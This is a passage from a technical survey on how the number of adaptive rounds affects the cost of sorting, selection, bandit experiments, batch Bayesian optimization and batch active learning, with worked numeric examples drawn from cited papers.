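The reason for the larger exponent is clearest with two rounds. Wang (2026), in *The Movement Complexity of Sorting*, uses an argument that also works for counting comparisons. A million items in their true order can be divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 consecutive items. The experimenter doesn't know the blocks when choosing the first round, so a comparison has about one chance in a thousand of involving two items from the same block. If the first round has 100 million comparisons, about 100,000 of them fall within a block, and they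 involve at most 200,000 items. The remaining items, at least 800,000, have not been compared with any item from their own block. Any two of them in the same block could still be neighbours in rank, in either order, so the second round must compare them directly. That takes about 320 million comparisons. For general *n*, blocks of √*n* items give the *n*^(3/2) bound.

Deterministic methods, which make no random choices, came close to this bound only gradually. According to Brânzei and colleagues, Häggkvist and Hell's 1981 method needed about *n*^(5/3) × log *n* comparisons in two rounds, and Bollobás and Thomason reduced this to *n*^(3/2) × log *n* in 1983. Alon and Azar later proved that deterministic methods need an extra factor of (log *n*)^(1/*r*).

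The difficulty is finding a fixed set of first-round pairs that reveals enough about every possible order. Pippenger used an *expander graph*, in which any two disjoint sets of more than *a* items have at least one compared pair between them. After such a round, only about *a* × log *n* candidates remain for any given rank. A random choice of pairs almost always has this property. Gasarch, Golub and Kruskal, in *Constant Time Parallel Sorting*, simulated the method on lists of 100 to 5,000 items and found that the first round made more comparisons than the second. The two rounds were best balanced when the probability of including each pair was 0.36 times the value in Pippenger's proof.

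When each round allows few comparisons, the classic method is a sorting network that Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi published in 1983. It takes on the order of log *n* rounds, but with a very large constant factor. In *Sorting in PRAM, Parallel Comparison Model and Parallel External Memory Model*, Sajith, Panda and Senko (2026) describe their algorithm as the first optimal one in Valiant's model since that network. With α*n* comparisons per round, it takes on the order of log *n*/log α rounds.

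These results change if the measure is the distance travelled to make the comparisons, not their number. In Wang's model, the items lie at fixed positions, and two reading heads travel to each pair along a route planned separately for each round. For items on a line, the distance needed to sort them grows as *n*² with one round, *n*^(5/3) with two and *n*^(11/7) with three, and no number of rounds brings it below *n*^(3/2). The excess over 3/2 is half of 1/(2^*r* − 1), the term in the exponent for finding the largest item. Under this measure, sorting gets most of the benefit of adaptivity from the first few rounds.

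### Random samples and the median

The log log *n* bound for the largest item applies only to deterministic methods, since the adversary has to know which pairs the algorithm will compare. Maghraby (2011), in *CSE 6512, Lecture 17*, describes a method that escapes the bound by sampling. For a million items, it can work like this:

1. Pick 1,000 items at random and compare all pairs of them, which takes 499,500 comparisons.
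2. Compare the winner with the other 999,000 items and discard every item that loses. On average, about 1,000 items survive.
3. Compare all pairs of survivors, which takes about a million comparisons on average.

The average total is 2.5 million comparisons, and the answer is always correct. With samples of √*n* items, the average stays near 2.5*n* for any *n*, so three rounds are always enough. Braverman and colleagues prove that with only two rounds, even randomized methods need on the order of *n*^(4/3) comparisons, so randomness does not improve the exponent. For sorting, randomness removes only logarithmic factors, so sorting with a near-linear number of comparisons still takes about log *n* rounds.

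Finding the median, or the item of any other given rank, is called *selection*. Trevisan (2023), in *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons*, reports that the best deterministic methods have the same exponent as for the largest item, 1 + 1/(2^*r* − 1), with extra logarithmic factors. By this measure, selection is closer to finding the largest item than to sorting, even though the median has to be placed between half a million smaller items and half a million larger ones. An item that is clearly too large or too small to be the median can be dropped, just as a loser can in a search for the largest.

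Randomized selection also needs only a few rounds. *Parallel Algorithms for Select and Partition with Noisy Comparisons* (2016) studies the closely related task of separating the top *k* items from the rest. Its four-round method takes O(*n*) comparisons and almost never makes a mistake. A three-round method takes more by a factor of a power of log *n*, and Bollobás and Brightwell had already shown that three rounds cannot achieve O(*n*). A two-round method with a near-linear number of comparisons puts somewhat more than √*n* items on the wrong side, and no two-round method can do much better with that many comparisons.

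### Sorting only the top of the list

*Sorted top-k* is the task of finding the best *k* of *n* items and putting them in order, without ordering the rest, as a recommendation system may need to do. Braverman and colleagues found how many comparisons this takes, and the number lies between what is needed to find the largest item and what is needed to sort the whole list. Two rounds take on the order of *n*√*k* + *n*^(4/3) comparisons. For a fixed number of rounds *r* of three or more, the number is *n*^(2/*r*) × *k*^((*r* − 1)/*r*) + *n*, up to logarithmic factors.

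So producing a short sorted list takes almost no extra comparisons. In two rounds, the term with *k* stays below *n*^(4/3) until *k* reaches *n*^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million items. For the same million items, the number of comparisons stays near-linear in three rounds until *k* reaches √*n*, or 1,000, and in four rounds until *k* reaches 10,000. When *k* equals *n*, the formula gives *n*^(1 + 1/*r*), the number of comparisons for a full sort.

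An experimenter with unlimited rounds could find the top *k* items and then sort them, but this wastes rounds when there are few. The method of Braverman and colleagues starts sorting before it knows the top *k*. It uses pivots to cut the order into chunks, then sorts only the chunks that might contain top items. Their lower bound holds because every method must use much of the first one or two rounds on items outside the top *k*.

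### Comparisons that are sometimes wrong

Suppose each comparison gives the wrong answer with probability 1/3, independently of the others. Repeating every comparison about log *n* times and taking the majority answer makes all the answers reliable, but multiplies the number of comparisons by about log *n*.

Much of this repetition is unnecessary for finding the largest item, even in a single round. Braverman and colleagues arrange the items in a knockout bracket and compare every pair, with more repetitions for pairs that would meet early. The largest item has to survive many early matches, so those must be more reliable. About half of all pairs could meet only in the final, a quarter only in the semi-finals, and so on. Each earlier stage adds only a constant number of repetitions per pair, so the total number of comparisons is still of order *n*². With two rounds, the total likewise stays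 at order *n*^(4/3). Sorting does need the extra factor of log *n*, in one round and in two.

With enough rounds, O(*n*) noisy comparisons can find the largest item. Goyal and Saks showed that about log\* *n* rounds are necessary and sufficient. *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model* (Cohen-Addad, Mallmann-Trenn and Mathieu, 2018) extended the result to any number of rounds. Its algorithm first finds a strong benchmark item. For a million items, it samples about 10,000 and then about 100 of those, and uses the best of the 100 to screen the 10,000. The best of the 10,000 is typically among the top few hundred of the million.

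The remaining rounds compare the other items with this benchmark and remove those that lose most of their comparisons. When *n*/*m* candidates are left, *n* comparisons allow *m* for each. The chance that an inferior item wins a majority by luck falls exponentially in *m*. If that chance were 2^−*m*, at most *n*/2^*m* inferior items would remain, and each candidate could have 2^*m* comparisons in the next round. Starting from one comparison each, the number would grow to 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536. The number of inferior items would fall from a million to 500,000, 250,000, 62,500, 15 and then none. The number of rounds is therefore about log\* *n*. The algorithm also makes fewer comparisons in each successive round, so the total stays proportional to *n*.

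With a smaller, fixed number of rounds, the number of comparisons grows as *n* × log log ... log *n*, with another logarithm for each additional round. Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that no algorithm can save more than a constant number of rounds. Their bound also applies if each query returns a noisy score of a single item, as when a reviewer grades one conference paper. Since log\* *n* is small, noise adds only a few rounds in practice, though the constant factors in the number of comparisons are large. The model assumes that every comparison is equally reliable, however close the two items are, unlike best-arm identification, where close options are harder to tell apart.

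Finding all of the top *k* items takes more comparisons, on the order of *n* × log *k*, even with unlimited rounds. If any *k* items from the top 1.1*k* are acceptable, a constant number of comparisons per item is enough, again in about log\* *n* rounds.

### Near ties with arbitrary results

Repeating a comparison does not help if similar items give the same wrong answer every time. In the *adversarial comparison* model, the result is correct if two values differ by more than 1, and otherwise an adversary can choose it. With the values 0, 1 and 2, the adversary can report that 0 beats 1 and 1 beats 2, while 2 correctly beats 0. These results form a cycle that does not show which item is which, so no method can guarantee an answer less than 2 below the maximum.

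Gopi, Kamath and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Locally Private Hypothesis Selection* when choosing which of *k* candidate distributions best fits people's private data. A comparison of two distributions is reliable only if one fits clearly better. To protect privacy, each comparison uses data from a new group of people, so the number of comparisons determines how many people are needed.

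Comparing all pairs and choosing the item with the most wins gives an answer within 2 of the maximum. The grouping method still works in *r* rounds, but each round can add another 2 to the error. To prevent these errors from adding up, Gopi and colleagues add a random sample of all the items to the last round. If many items are within 1 of the maximum, the sample probably contains one of them. If few are, the largest item probably isn't compared with any of them in the early rounds and reaches the last round undefeated. Either way, the answer is within 3 of the maximum with 90% probability.

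The number of comparisons needed is again about *n*^(1 + 1/(2^*r* − 1)), and Gopi and colleagues prove that this is close to the minimum even for randomized methods. The three-round sampling method no longer works, because the adversary can let every item within 1 of the sample's winner beat that winner, so few items drop out if many are that close. Keeping the number of comparisons near-linear therefore takes on the order of log log *n* rounds, compared with three when all comparisons are accurate.

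Sorting also loses accuracy. Trevisan gives a method for *d* rounds that takes *n*^(1 + O(1/*d*)) × *d* comparisons and misorders two items only if they differ by at most 2*d*. The constant in the exponent is large because the method uses the network of Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi, so Trevisan also gives a version with exponent 1 + 2/√*d*, which is better for small *d*. A randomized method with about log *n* rounds needs only O(*n* × log² *n*) comparisons and, with high probability, misorders only items that differ by at most 4.

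## Noisy trials in batches: bandits and Bayesian optimization

Whether one patient recovers is only weak evidence about a treatment. Experimenters therefore have to repeat trials, and they need far more repetitions to compare options of similar quality than options that differ greatly. Statisticians call this problem the *multi-armed bandit*, after a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each option is an *arm*, and each trial of an arm returns its average value plus random noise. An arm's *gap* is the difference between its average and that of the best arm.

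If single results vary by about 1, the average of *t* trials is typically off by about 1/√*t*. Telling two arms apart therefore takes on the order of 1/gap² trials of each, or 100 trials for a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 for a gap of 0.01.

The disadvantage of working in batches depends on the experimenter's goal. A doctor who treats patients during the trial wants low *regret*, the total value lost by not using the best arm every time. A large first batch can raise regret because many patients get an inferior treatment before anyone reads the results. In *best-arm identification*, only the final recommendation matters, and the experimenter wants to reach it in as few trials as possible.

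### Elimination in growing batches

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) analyses a simple method for keeping regret low with a fixed number of rounds. In every round but the last, the experimenter tries all remaining arms equally often, then drops those whose average result is clearly worse than the best arm's. The margin for "clearly worse" shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of trials per arm, so later rounds can separate closer arms. The last round uses only the arm with the best average.

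The main decision is how long each batch should be. Suppose that there are two arms with a gap of at most 1, and *T* trials in *M* batches. Let *t*₁ be the number of trials completed by the end of the first batch, *t*₂ the number by the end of the second, and so on. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best schedule follows in four steps:

1. The first batch can lose up to 1 per trial, so its regret is at most *t*₁.
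2. After *t*₁ trials, the worse arm survives only if its gap is at most about 1/√*t*₁, so the second batch loses at most about *t*₂/√*t*₁. The third loses at most about *t*₃/√*t*₂.
3. Lengthening a batch raises its own regret but lowers the regret of the next. The best compromise gives every batch the same limit, *a*. Then *t*₁ = *a*, *t*₂ = *a*√*t*₁ = *a*^(3/2) and *t*₃ = *a*√*t*₂ = *a*^(7/4). After *M* batches, the total is *a*^(2 − 2^(1 − *M*)).
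4. This total must equal *T*, so *a* = *T*^(1/(2 − 2^(1 − *M*))).

| Batches | Exponent of *T* | Regret for a million trials | Trials completed after each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000; 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 | 2,700; 139,000; 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000; 1,000,000 |
| Fully adaptive | 1/2 | 1,000 | |

A second batch cuts the regret by a factor of 100, and a third cuts it by a further factor of almost four. With five batches, the regret would be about 1,250. The batches must grow longer, because with four equal batches the first alone would hold 250,000 trials and could incur regret of that order.

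The exponent is 1/2 plus half of 1/(2^*M* − 1), and the same fraction 1/(2^*M* − 1) appears in the exponent for finding the largest item by comparisons. With *K* arms instead of two, the regret grows by a factor of about √*K*.

No other schedule does much better. Suppose that *t* trials are complete when a batch begins, and that the gap is about 1/√*t*. The experimenter cannot yet reliably tell which arm is better, and may use the worse one throughout the batch. In any schedule, at least one batch is so long, compared with the trials before it, that this loss is of order *a*. Gao and colleagues prove that choosing each batch's length after seeing earlier results lowers the worst-case regret by at most a factor of order *M*², ignoring logarithms.

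### How many rounds match full adaptivity

With *M* batches and *T* trials, the regret is *T*^(1/(2(2^*M* − 1))) times the fully adaptive level. This factor is close to 1 once 2^*M* is as large as log₂ *T*, so about log₂ log₂ *T* batches are enough, or 4.3 for a million trials. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir showed in 2013 that order log log *T* batches suffice, and Perchet and colleagues worked out the tradeoff between batches and regret for two arms in 2016. Gao and colleagues extended it to any number of arms and proved that order log log *T* batches are also necessary.

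This two-batch schedule protects against the worst possible gap but wastes trials when the gap is large. With a gap of 0.5, it uses the worse arm for 5,000 of its first 10,000 trials and loses 2,500. A fully adaptive experimenter would drop that arm after perhaps a hundred trials and lose about 25.

Keeping regret near the minimum for every gap requires shorter early batches. The standard schedule multiplies the number of trials by the same factor, *T*^(1/*M*), in each round. An inferior arm then stays in use at most about *T*^(1/*M*) times as long as necessary, which raises regret by the same factor. For a million trials, the factor falls from 1,000 with two rounds to 10 with six, as in searching an ordered list.

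Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* that order log *T* rounds are enough to match the fully adaptive regret up to a constant factor, whatever the gap between treatments. Gao and colleagues' lower bound on the number of rounds is almost as high, at log *T*/log log *T*. An experimenter who only wants to limit the worst possible loss can therefore manage with log log *T* rounds, but needs about log *T* to also abandon a clearly inferior treatment as soon as the evidence allows.

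For this second goal, adjusting batch lengths along the way does help. Gao and colleagues' bound for a fixed schedule is proportional to the number of arms divided by the smallest gap. Esfandiari and colleagues shorten later batches when few arms remain, and their bound has the sum of 1/gap over the inferior arms in place of that ratio. Suppose one of 100 arms is the best, another is 0.01 worse and the other 98 are 1 worse. The ratio is then 10,000, while the sum is 198.

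All these results assume that an arm's average stays the same over time. Esfandiari and colleagues also considered rewards that an adversary sets in advance, so that past results need not predict future ones. The regret, measured against the best single arm in hindsight, is then at least of order *T* divided by the number of batches. With two arms and a million trials, the regret with ten batches can be on the order of 100,000, and reducing it to the fully adaptive level of about 1,400 takes on the order of 700 batches.

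### Finding the best arm

When only the final recommendation matters, a single round needs on the order of log *n*/gap² trials of each of *n* arms, where the gap is the difference in average reward between the best and second-best arms. The logarithm appears because an inferior arm is more likely to look best by luck when there are more arms. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, showed how quickly extra rounds remove this factor. In their problem, each arm is a coin and the experimenter looks for the one most likely to land heads.

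With a million coins, the single-round plan tosses each one about 20/gap² times, ignoring constants. A two-round plan first tosses each coin about 4.3/gap² times and keeps the one in 20 with the most heads (4.3 is the base-2 logarithm of 20). These estimates are too rough to identify the best coin, but good enough to keep it on the shortlist. The second round tests the 50,000 survivors thoroughly, which adds less than 1/gap² tosses per original coin. In total, the two-round plan uses about a quarter as many tosses as the single-round plan.

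Each additional round applies the logarithm once more. With about log\* *n* rounds, a plan needs a number of tosses of the same order as a fully adaptive plan, and Agarwal and colleagues proved that no plan can achieve this in substantially fewer rounds. For a million coins that is about five rounds, as in the search for the largest item by noisy comparisons. Earlier algorithms took about log *n* rounds, or 20.

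To use this result, the experimenter must know a lower limit on the gap, and the plan treats every arm as if it were nearly as good as the best. In the example with 100 arms and a smallest gap of 0.01, *n*/gap² is 1,000,000. A plan that quickly drops the 98 bad arms needs only about the sum of 1/gap² over the inferior arms, which is 10,098.

An experimenter who does not know the gaps can approach this lower number of trials by testing for large gaps first and halving the target gap each round. Reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about seven rounds. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019) proved in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* that such savings require at least about log(1/gap)/log log(1/gap) rounds, so a smaller gap requires more rounds as well as more trials.

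*Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that nearly matches this bound, using on the order of log(1/gap) rounds on average. Some earlier batched algorithms guaranteed a limit on the number of trials only if they returned the best arm, and could run indefinitely if they dropped it by mistake. The new algorithm checks for this mistake.

Jin and colleagues also show that three rounds are enough, on average, when the permitted chance of error is extremely small. The number of trials then grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by that chance, so a first batch that estimates all the gaps is small compared with the total. The algorithm uses these estimates to calculate how many trials each arm needs. As the permitted chance of error approaches zero, it needs as few trials as any fully adaptive method. In simulations, it took far fewer rounds than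 the leading fully adaptive algorithm and not many more trials.

Extra equipment cannot make up for missing rounds if each arm yields only one result per round. *Best Arm Identification in Batched Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of finding the social network user who is most active on a topic. Analysts can follow a huge number of users at once, but each relevant event gives one observation per user, and there may be only a few events. If the analysts follow everyone throughout, a standard bound on the chance of choosing the wrong user is *K* × exp(−*R* × gap²/4) for *K* users and *R* rounds. With a million users and a gap of 0.5, the bound falls below 1 only after 221 rounds.

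Cao and colleagues therefore aim for a good arm instead of the best one. Their method drops an arm early if its total falls below a threshold, without comparing it with the others, and then tests the remaining arms equally. Dropping the best arm by mistake does little harm when there are so many arms that others are almost as good.

### Parallel experimenters who seldom communicate

In a team, each experimenter can adapt to their own results immediately but may learn the others' results only occasionally. Tao and colleagues study this arrangement for *k* experimenters. In their model, a round is the period between two exchanges of results, and each experimenter may run many trials in sequence during a round. One of their examples is robots exploring the deep sea or Mars, where communication takes time and energy. They define the *speedup* as the time the best method for one experimenter would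 take, divided by the time the team takes.

With one round, the *k* experimenters get no speedup, because they never exchange results and each must find the best arm alone. Hillel and colleagues, who introduced the model in 2013, showed that two rounds give a speedup of about √*k* and that no method can do better, up to logarithmic factors. Tao and colleagues extended the method to *R* rounds, with a speedup of about *k*^((*R* − 1)/*R*) when the team has a fixed amount of time. For 1,000 experimenters, the formula gives a speedup of 32 with two rounds, 100 with three, 178 with four and 373 with seven. Nearly full speedup takes about log *k* rounds, and Tao and colleagues prove that at least log *k*/log log *k* are needed.

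The hard case in the proof has arms at many levels of quality. About half the arms have a gap of 1/4, a quarter have a gap of 1/8, and so on. An efficient experimenter drops each level as soon as the evidence allows and uses the saved trials on the levels that remain. A team that seldom shares results cannot do this, because no member alone has enough evidence to tell which arms to drop.

The team needs more exchanges if it has no fixed deadline and must continue until it reaches a chosen level of confidence. The speedup is then about *k* × gap^(2/(*R* − 1)). With 1,000 experimenters and a gap of 0.01, the speedup is about 10 for three rounds, 100 for five and 316 for nine. Without a suitable deadline to indicate how many trials the problem needs, the team has to find this out over several rounds.

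### Batches when settings vary continuously

Many experiments have settings, such as temperature or concentration, that can take any value within a range. The experimenter cannot try every value, so must use each result as evidence about nearby settings. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives every setting a predicted value and an uncertainty. Its *kernel* specifies how strongly the values at two settings are correlated, usually based on the distance between them.

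*Bayesian optimization* uses such a model to choose experiments. One common rule picks the setting with the highest *upper confidence bound*, which is the prediction plus a multiple of the uncertainty. Another picks the setting with the largest *expected improvement* over the best result so far. Both rules favour settings with good predicted results or high uncertainty.

These rules cause trouble in a batch because the settings with the highest scores are often close together. An experimenter who took the top ten might run almost the same experiment ten times. The model's uncertainty, however, depends on which settings are tried, not on the results, so the experimenter can update it before a trial finishes. Suppose that the values at two settings each have variance 1 before any trial, that their correlation is 0.9, and that measurement noise has variance 0.1. A trial at one setting reduces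 the variance at the other to 1 − 0.9²/1.1, or about 0.26, whatever the result. The new prediction there is about 0.82 times the result, so it can't be computed until the trial finishes.

Desautels, Krause and Burdick used this property in GP-BUCB, published in 2014. After choosing the first experiment of a batch, GP-BUCB enters a provisional result equal to the model's prediction. This leaves all the predictions unchanged but reduces the uncertainty nearby, so the next choice tends to lie elsewhere. When the batch is complete, the real results replace the provisional ones.

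Parallel *Thompson sampling* uses randomness to vary the settings within a batch. For each experiment, it draws a random function that is consistent with the results so far and picks the setting where that function is highest. The functions and the chosen settings differ when the data leave much doubt, and become more alike as evidence accumulates.

Both methods usually work with batches of fixed size, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of trials. Li and Scarlett (2022), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, asked how few rounds are enough if batches can grow. Their method fills a batch by repeatedly choosing the setting with the greatest uncertainty, which it can do without waiting for results. Once the results are in, it drops every setting whose upper confidence bound is below the highest lower confidence bound, as in elimination among separate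 arms. For 1,000 trials, it uses four batches of 32, 179, 424 and 365.

About log log *T* batches are again enough for near-optimal regret. For a fixed number of batches, the exponent of *T* in the regret depends on how smooth the unknown function is. With a kernel for very smooth functions, the exponent is the same as for separate arms, 2/3 for two batches and 4/7 for three, but this ignores logarithmic factors that can be large when there are many settings. For rougher functions, the regret is higher but adaptivity matters less. With five settings and the Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2, a common choice for moderately smooth functions, a million trials give a regret of about 63,000 in two batches, 37,000 in three and 33,000 in four, compared with 32,000 with full adaptivity.

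Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026), in *Batched Kernelized Bandits*, found almost exactly how many rounds are needed when *T* is large. The number is about log₂ log₂ *T* for very smooth functions and half that in the five-setting example, where the outer logarithm has base 4. A hard problem needs fewer rounds because the experimenter would learn almost nothing about it from small batches. Ma and colleagues also proved that choosing batch lengths based on earlier results gives almost no advantage in the worst case. The same number of rounds is enough to find a setting that still works well after a small adversarial change, which is useful when a manufacturing process cannot hold its settings exactly.

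The bounds would be different for a laboratory that cares only about its final recommendation. Li and Scarlett show that one batch of *N* trials, each at the most uncertain setting, limits the uncertainty at every setting. The best-looking setting is then close to the true optimum, and the guarantee is within logarithmic factors of the best possible for a fully adaptive method. So in the worst case, extra rounds reduce the losses during the experiment but hardly improve the final recommendation.

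That worst case is a function that is flat except for one narrow peak, so results elsewhere don't show where the peak is. If the function slopes towards its optimum, early results show where to look next, and adaptivity can save many trials. How much extra rounds help in a real laboratory therefore depends on the shape of the functions it is optimizing.

### Tests in simulation and on laboratory data

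Li and Scarlett ran 1,000 trials on each of two invented functions of two variables, using three, four or six batches, and compared the regret with that of GP-UCB, a fully adaptive method. GP-UCB had the lowest regret. Fewer batches tended to give higher regret, but the differences between three, four and six were often small. Batches of equal length did much worse than batches that grew in length, especially when there were few batches.

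These were averages of only ten runs, and the ranking also depended on how much weight the methods gave to uncertainty relative to predicted value. When that weight grew over time, as theory suggests it should, GP-UCB explored too much on one of the functions and its regret rose considerably.

Many automated laboratories have no distinct rounds. A robot arm passes each sample from one station to the next, and a new experiment starts as soon as the first station is free. The software therefore has to choose the next experiment without the results of those still in progress. Wen, Zeitler and Rupnow (2023), in *Search Strategies for Self-driving Laboratories with Pending Experiments*, simulated this with 0, 1, 3, 5 or 7 pending experiments, in campaigns of 100 observations. One of their three test functions, fitted to 177 real experiments, modeled coating conductivity as a function of seven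 settings.

Regret in this test was the gap between the best result so far and the true maximum, summed over the campaign. It rose with the number of pending experiments on all three functions, roughly linearly on one. But eight equally fast stations can complete 100 experiments in the time one station would take to complete about 13. Wen and colleagues conclude that a laboratory with expensive experiments may prefer to run them one at a time, while a laboratory with cheap experiments gains more from keeping every station busy.

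Wen and colleagues varied the delay, which is not equivalent to varying the number of rounds. With seven experiments always pending, every choice is made without the results of those seven. In a batch of eight, the first choice is missing no results and the last is missing seven, for an average of 3.5. However, the longest chain of dependent experiments is about the same length in both cases. With the delay, a result can influence only experiments that start at least eight places later, and with batches, only experiments in later batches.

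None of the selection rules tested was clearly best at coping with the delay. Adding settings hurt performance more than adding pending experiments did, and with more settings all the rules performed more like random choice on a function with one narrow peak. A campaign of 100 observations is short for such a function, so this result may not hold for easier ones.

How the software fills a batch can matter a great deal even when the number of rounds stays the same. In *Choosing a suitable acquisition function for batch Bayesian optimization*, Mia, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested three rules with batches of four, for up to 50 rounds after 24 initial trials. They repeated each test from 99 different starting sets. One rule picked settings one at a time and penalized those close to earlier choices. The other two chose all four jointly, one using upper confidence bounds and the other expected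 improvement.

On a six-variable function with a narrow peak, the model's final estimate of the maximum was off by an average of 1.7% of the function's range with one-at-a-time picks, 2.6% with joint upper confidence bounds, and 56% with joint expected improvement. When Mia and colleagues added noise to another function, the joint rules converged faster and depended less on the starting data than one-at-a-time picks did. They recommend joint upper confidence bounds when little is known about the function. Results on a model of solar-cell efficiency also supported this choice. The batch size was always four, so these tests do not measure how much the same laboratory would gain or lose with fewer rounds.

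The most extensive evidence from real materials comes from *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 63 benchmarks from 42 studies comparing adaptive campaigns with simpler plans. The *acceleration factor* is the number of experiments a reference plan needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the number the adaptive campaign needs. The reported factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

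The reference plan was usually random sampling, which doesn't depend on earlier results and so could run in a single round. On this interpretation, a typical laboratory would need about six times as many experiments to match an adaptive campaign in one round. For example, a laboratory with 300 test benches could expect one random batch to give a similar result to an adaptive campaign of 50 experiments. This sixfold increase is far smaller than the 500-fold increase from searching an ordered list of a million items in one round instead of two.

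The comparison is rough. Some benchmarks used human experts or another algorithm as the reference, and a well-designed single batch could do better than a random one. Most of the benchmarks replayed data from earlier experiments instead of running new ones, and the factor depends on the performance target the researchers choose. Only about 40% of the 111 publications that Adesiji and colleagues found on self-driving laboratories reported a benchmark, and laboratories with disappointing results may have been less likely to report one. The review did not compare different numbers of rounds, so it does not show how much of the sixfold saving a second or third round would capture.

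Acceleration tended to increase with the number of settings, unlike in Wen and colleagues' simulation, possibly because real materials usually have broader peaks than the hardest test functions, so each result is more informative about the rest of the range. In simulations with two settings, Adesiji and colleagues found that sharper peaks took more experiments to locate but also increased the advantage of adaptive choice over random sampling.

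The review's other measure, the *enhancement factor*, compares the best results of the two plans after the same number of experiments. In studies that measured the material property itself, the adaptive plan's best result was between one and two times as good. The advantage was greatest after 10 to 20 experiments per setting, or 60 to 120 experiments for a material with six settings. It then declined, because random sampling had covered the range well enough to find good results too. A laboratory that can run many hundreds of experiments at once therefore gains less from choosing them adaptively than one that can run only a hundred in total.

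## Choosing which examples to label, in batches

A program that learns to recognise tumours in scans needs examples that an expert has classified. Unlabelled scans may be plentiful, but each label takes the expert's time. Even the routine task of marking out the objects in one image cost an average of $6.40 in 2021, according to *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025). In *active learning*, the program, or *learner*, chooses which examples from a large unlabelled pool to have labelled.

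In *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions*, Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) count both the labels a learner requests and the batches it sends to annotators. They call the number of batches the *round complexity*. *Passive learning* takes a single round, in which annotators label a random sample. At the other extreme, the learner requests one label per round and uses the result to choose the next example.

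### From one round to many

A rule with a single cut-off, such as "positive if the reading is above *x*", is the standard example of how choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Learning the rule is a search in an ordered list, so about 10 well-chosen labels are enough to reach an error of 0.1%, compared with about 1,000 random ones. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues extend this to rules that depend on the sign of a polynomial, which can change several times along the line.

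Even when the labels are the signs of a quadratic, a learner that sees only labels must, in the worst case, label nearly every point, however many rounds it has. The quadratic may be negative on one short interval and positive everywhere else, and positive labels don't show where that interval is.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues therefore let the learner also ask for the sign of the slope, as one might ask a doctor whether a patient is recovering or getting worse. A quadratic's slope changes sign only once, so the learner can find the turning point by repeated halving. The curve only rises or only falls on each side of that point, so two more searches locate where the quadratic itself changes sign. For higher degrees, the learner also needs the signs of the higher derivatives, and works down from the highest. If any of these signs is unavailable, the learner must again label a number of points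 proportional to the size of the pool.

For a pool of *n* points and a polynomial of degree *g*, a fully adaptive learner needs on the order of *g*³ × log *n* queries to label every point correctly. To use fewer rounds, the learner can choose any α between 1/log *n* and 1. It then needs on the order of *g*³ × *n*^α/α queries in at most 1 + 2/α rounds on average. For a million points, *n*^α is 1,000 with five rounds, 100 with seven and 10 with thirteen. Searching an ordered list reaches the same powers of *n* in two, three and six rounds, so this method takes about twice as many rounds.

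A few batches are enough to save some labels in far more general problems. Suppose a learner can label 200 examples to find a single cut-off. If it chooses them all at random, the gap between the nearest labelled points on either side of the cut-off will contain about 1% of the pool. If it chooses 100 at random, the gap will contain about 2%, and labelling 100 more inside that gap will reduce it to about 0.04%. The second batch includes only examples to which the rules that fit the first batch give different labels.

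Hanneke (2011) proved in *Activized Learning* that a simple three-stage procedure can improve on any passive learning method in this way. Disagreement among the remaining rules over single examples is not always a good enough guide, so the procedure also uses small sets of examples that those rules could still label in every possible combination. The theorem requires error-free labels and a class of rules with finite *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label in every possible combination. The saving is certain only as the permitted error approaches zero, and it may be small. Hanneke's more elaborate procedure makes fuller use of sequential choice and often saves far more. Both results concern the number of labels needed to find a good rule, and checking that the rule is good can take many more.

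The cheapest plan may lie between the one with the fewest labels and the one with the fewest rounds. *Buy-in-Bulk Active Learning* considers annotators who charge less per label for larger batches, and finds that large batches are often worth buying even if they raise the total number of labels. Suppose each round costs 100 dollars to organize and each label costs 1 dollar. Finding a cut-off among a million ordered examples costs 2,020 dollars in 20 rounds of one label, 2,198 dollars in two rounds of 999 labels each, and 524 dollars in four rounds of 31 labels each.

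### Why the most uncertain examples make a poor batch

The simplest way to fill a batch of 100 is to take the 100 examples the current model is most uncertain about. As in Bayesian optimization, these examples are often nearly alike. If the model is uncertain about huskies photographed in snow, the batch may consist of 100 such photographs, even though the first few labels would fix the problem and the rest would be wasted.

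A greedy learner avoids some of this waste by adding examples to the batch one at a time, always choosing the one that adds most to those already chosen. In *Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization*, Chen and Krause (2013) proved a limit on the factor by which this method can be worse than the best possible plan with the same batch size. The proof requires diminishing returns, meaning that an example adds less when the learner already has more labels. One measure with this property is how much the labels shrink the set of rules that still fit them, according to the survey *Active Learning* (2020).

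Chen and Krause also proved a second theorem, which shows that the greedy batch plan is competitive with a fully sequential one in some cases. But Gentile, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Fast Rates in Pool-Based Batch Active Learning*, point out that this theorem does not apply to active learning and that the first assumes labels without errors. They set out to prove a guarantee for noisy labels.

### Balancing uncertainty against variety

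In the basic version of their method, each example has *d* numerical features, and a weighted sum of the features gives it a score between −1 and 1. The probability of a positive label is (1 + score)/2, so a score near zero means the label is almost a coin toss. The learner doesn't know the weights. It also can't average out the noise by requesting the same label again, unlike an experimenter who can repeat a trial of a bandit arm.

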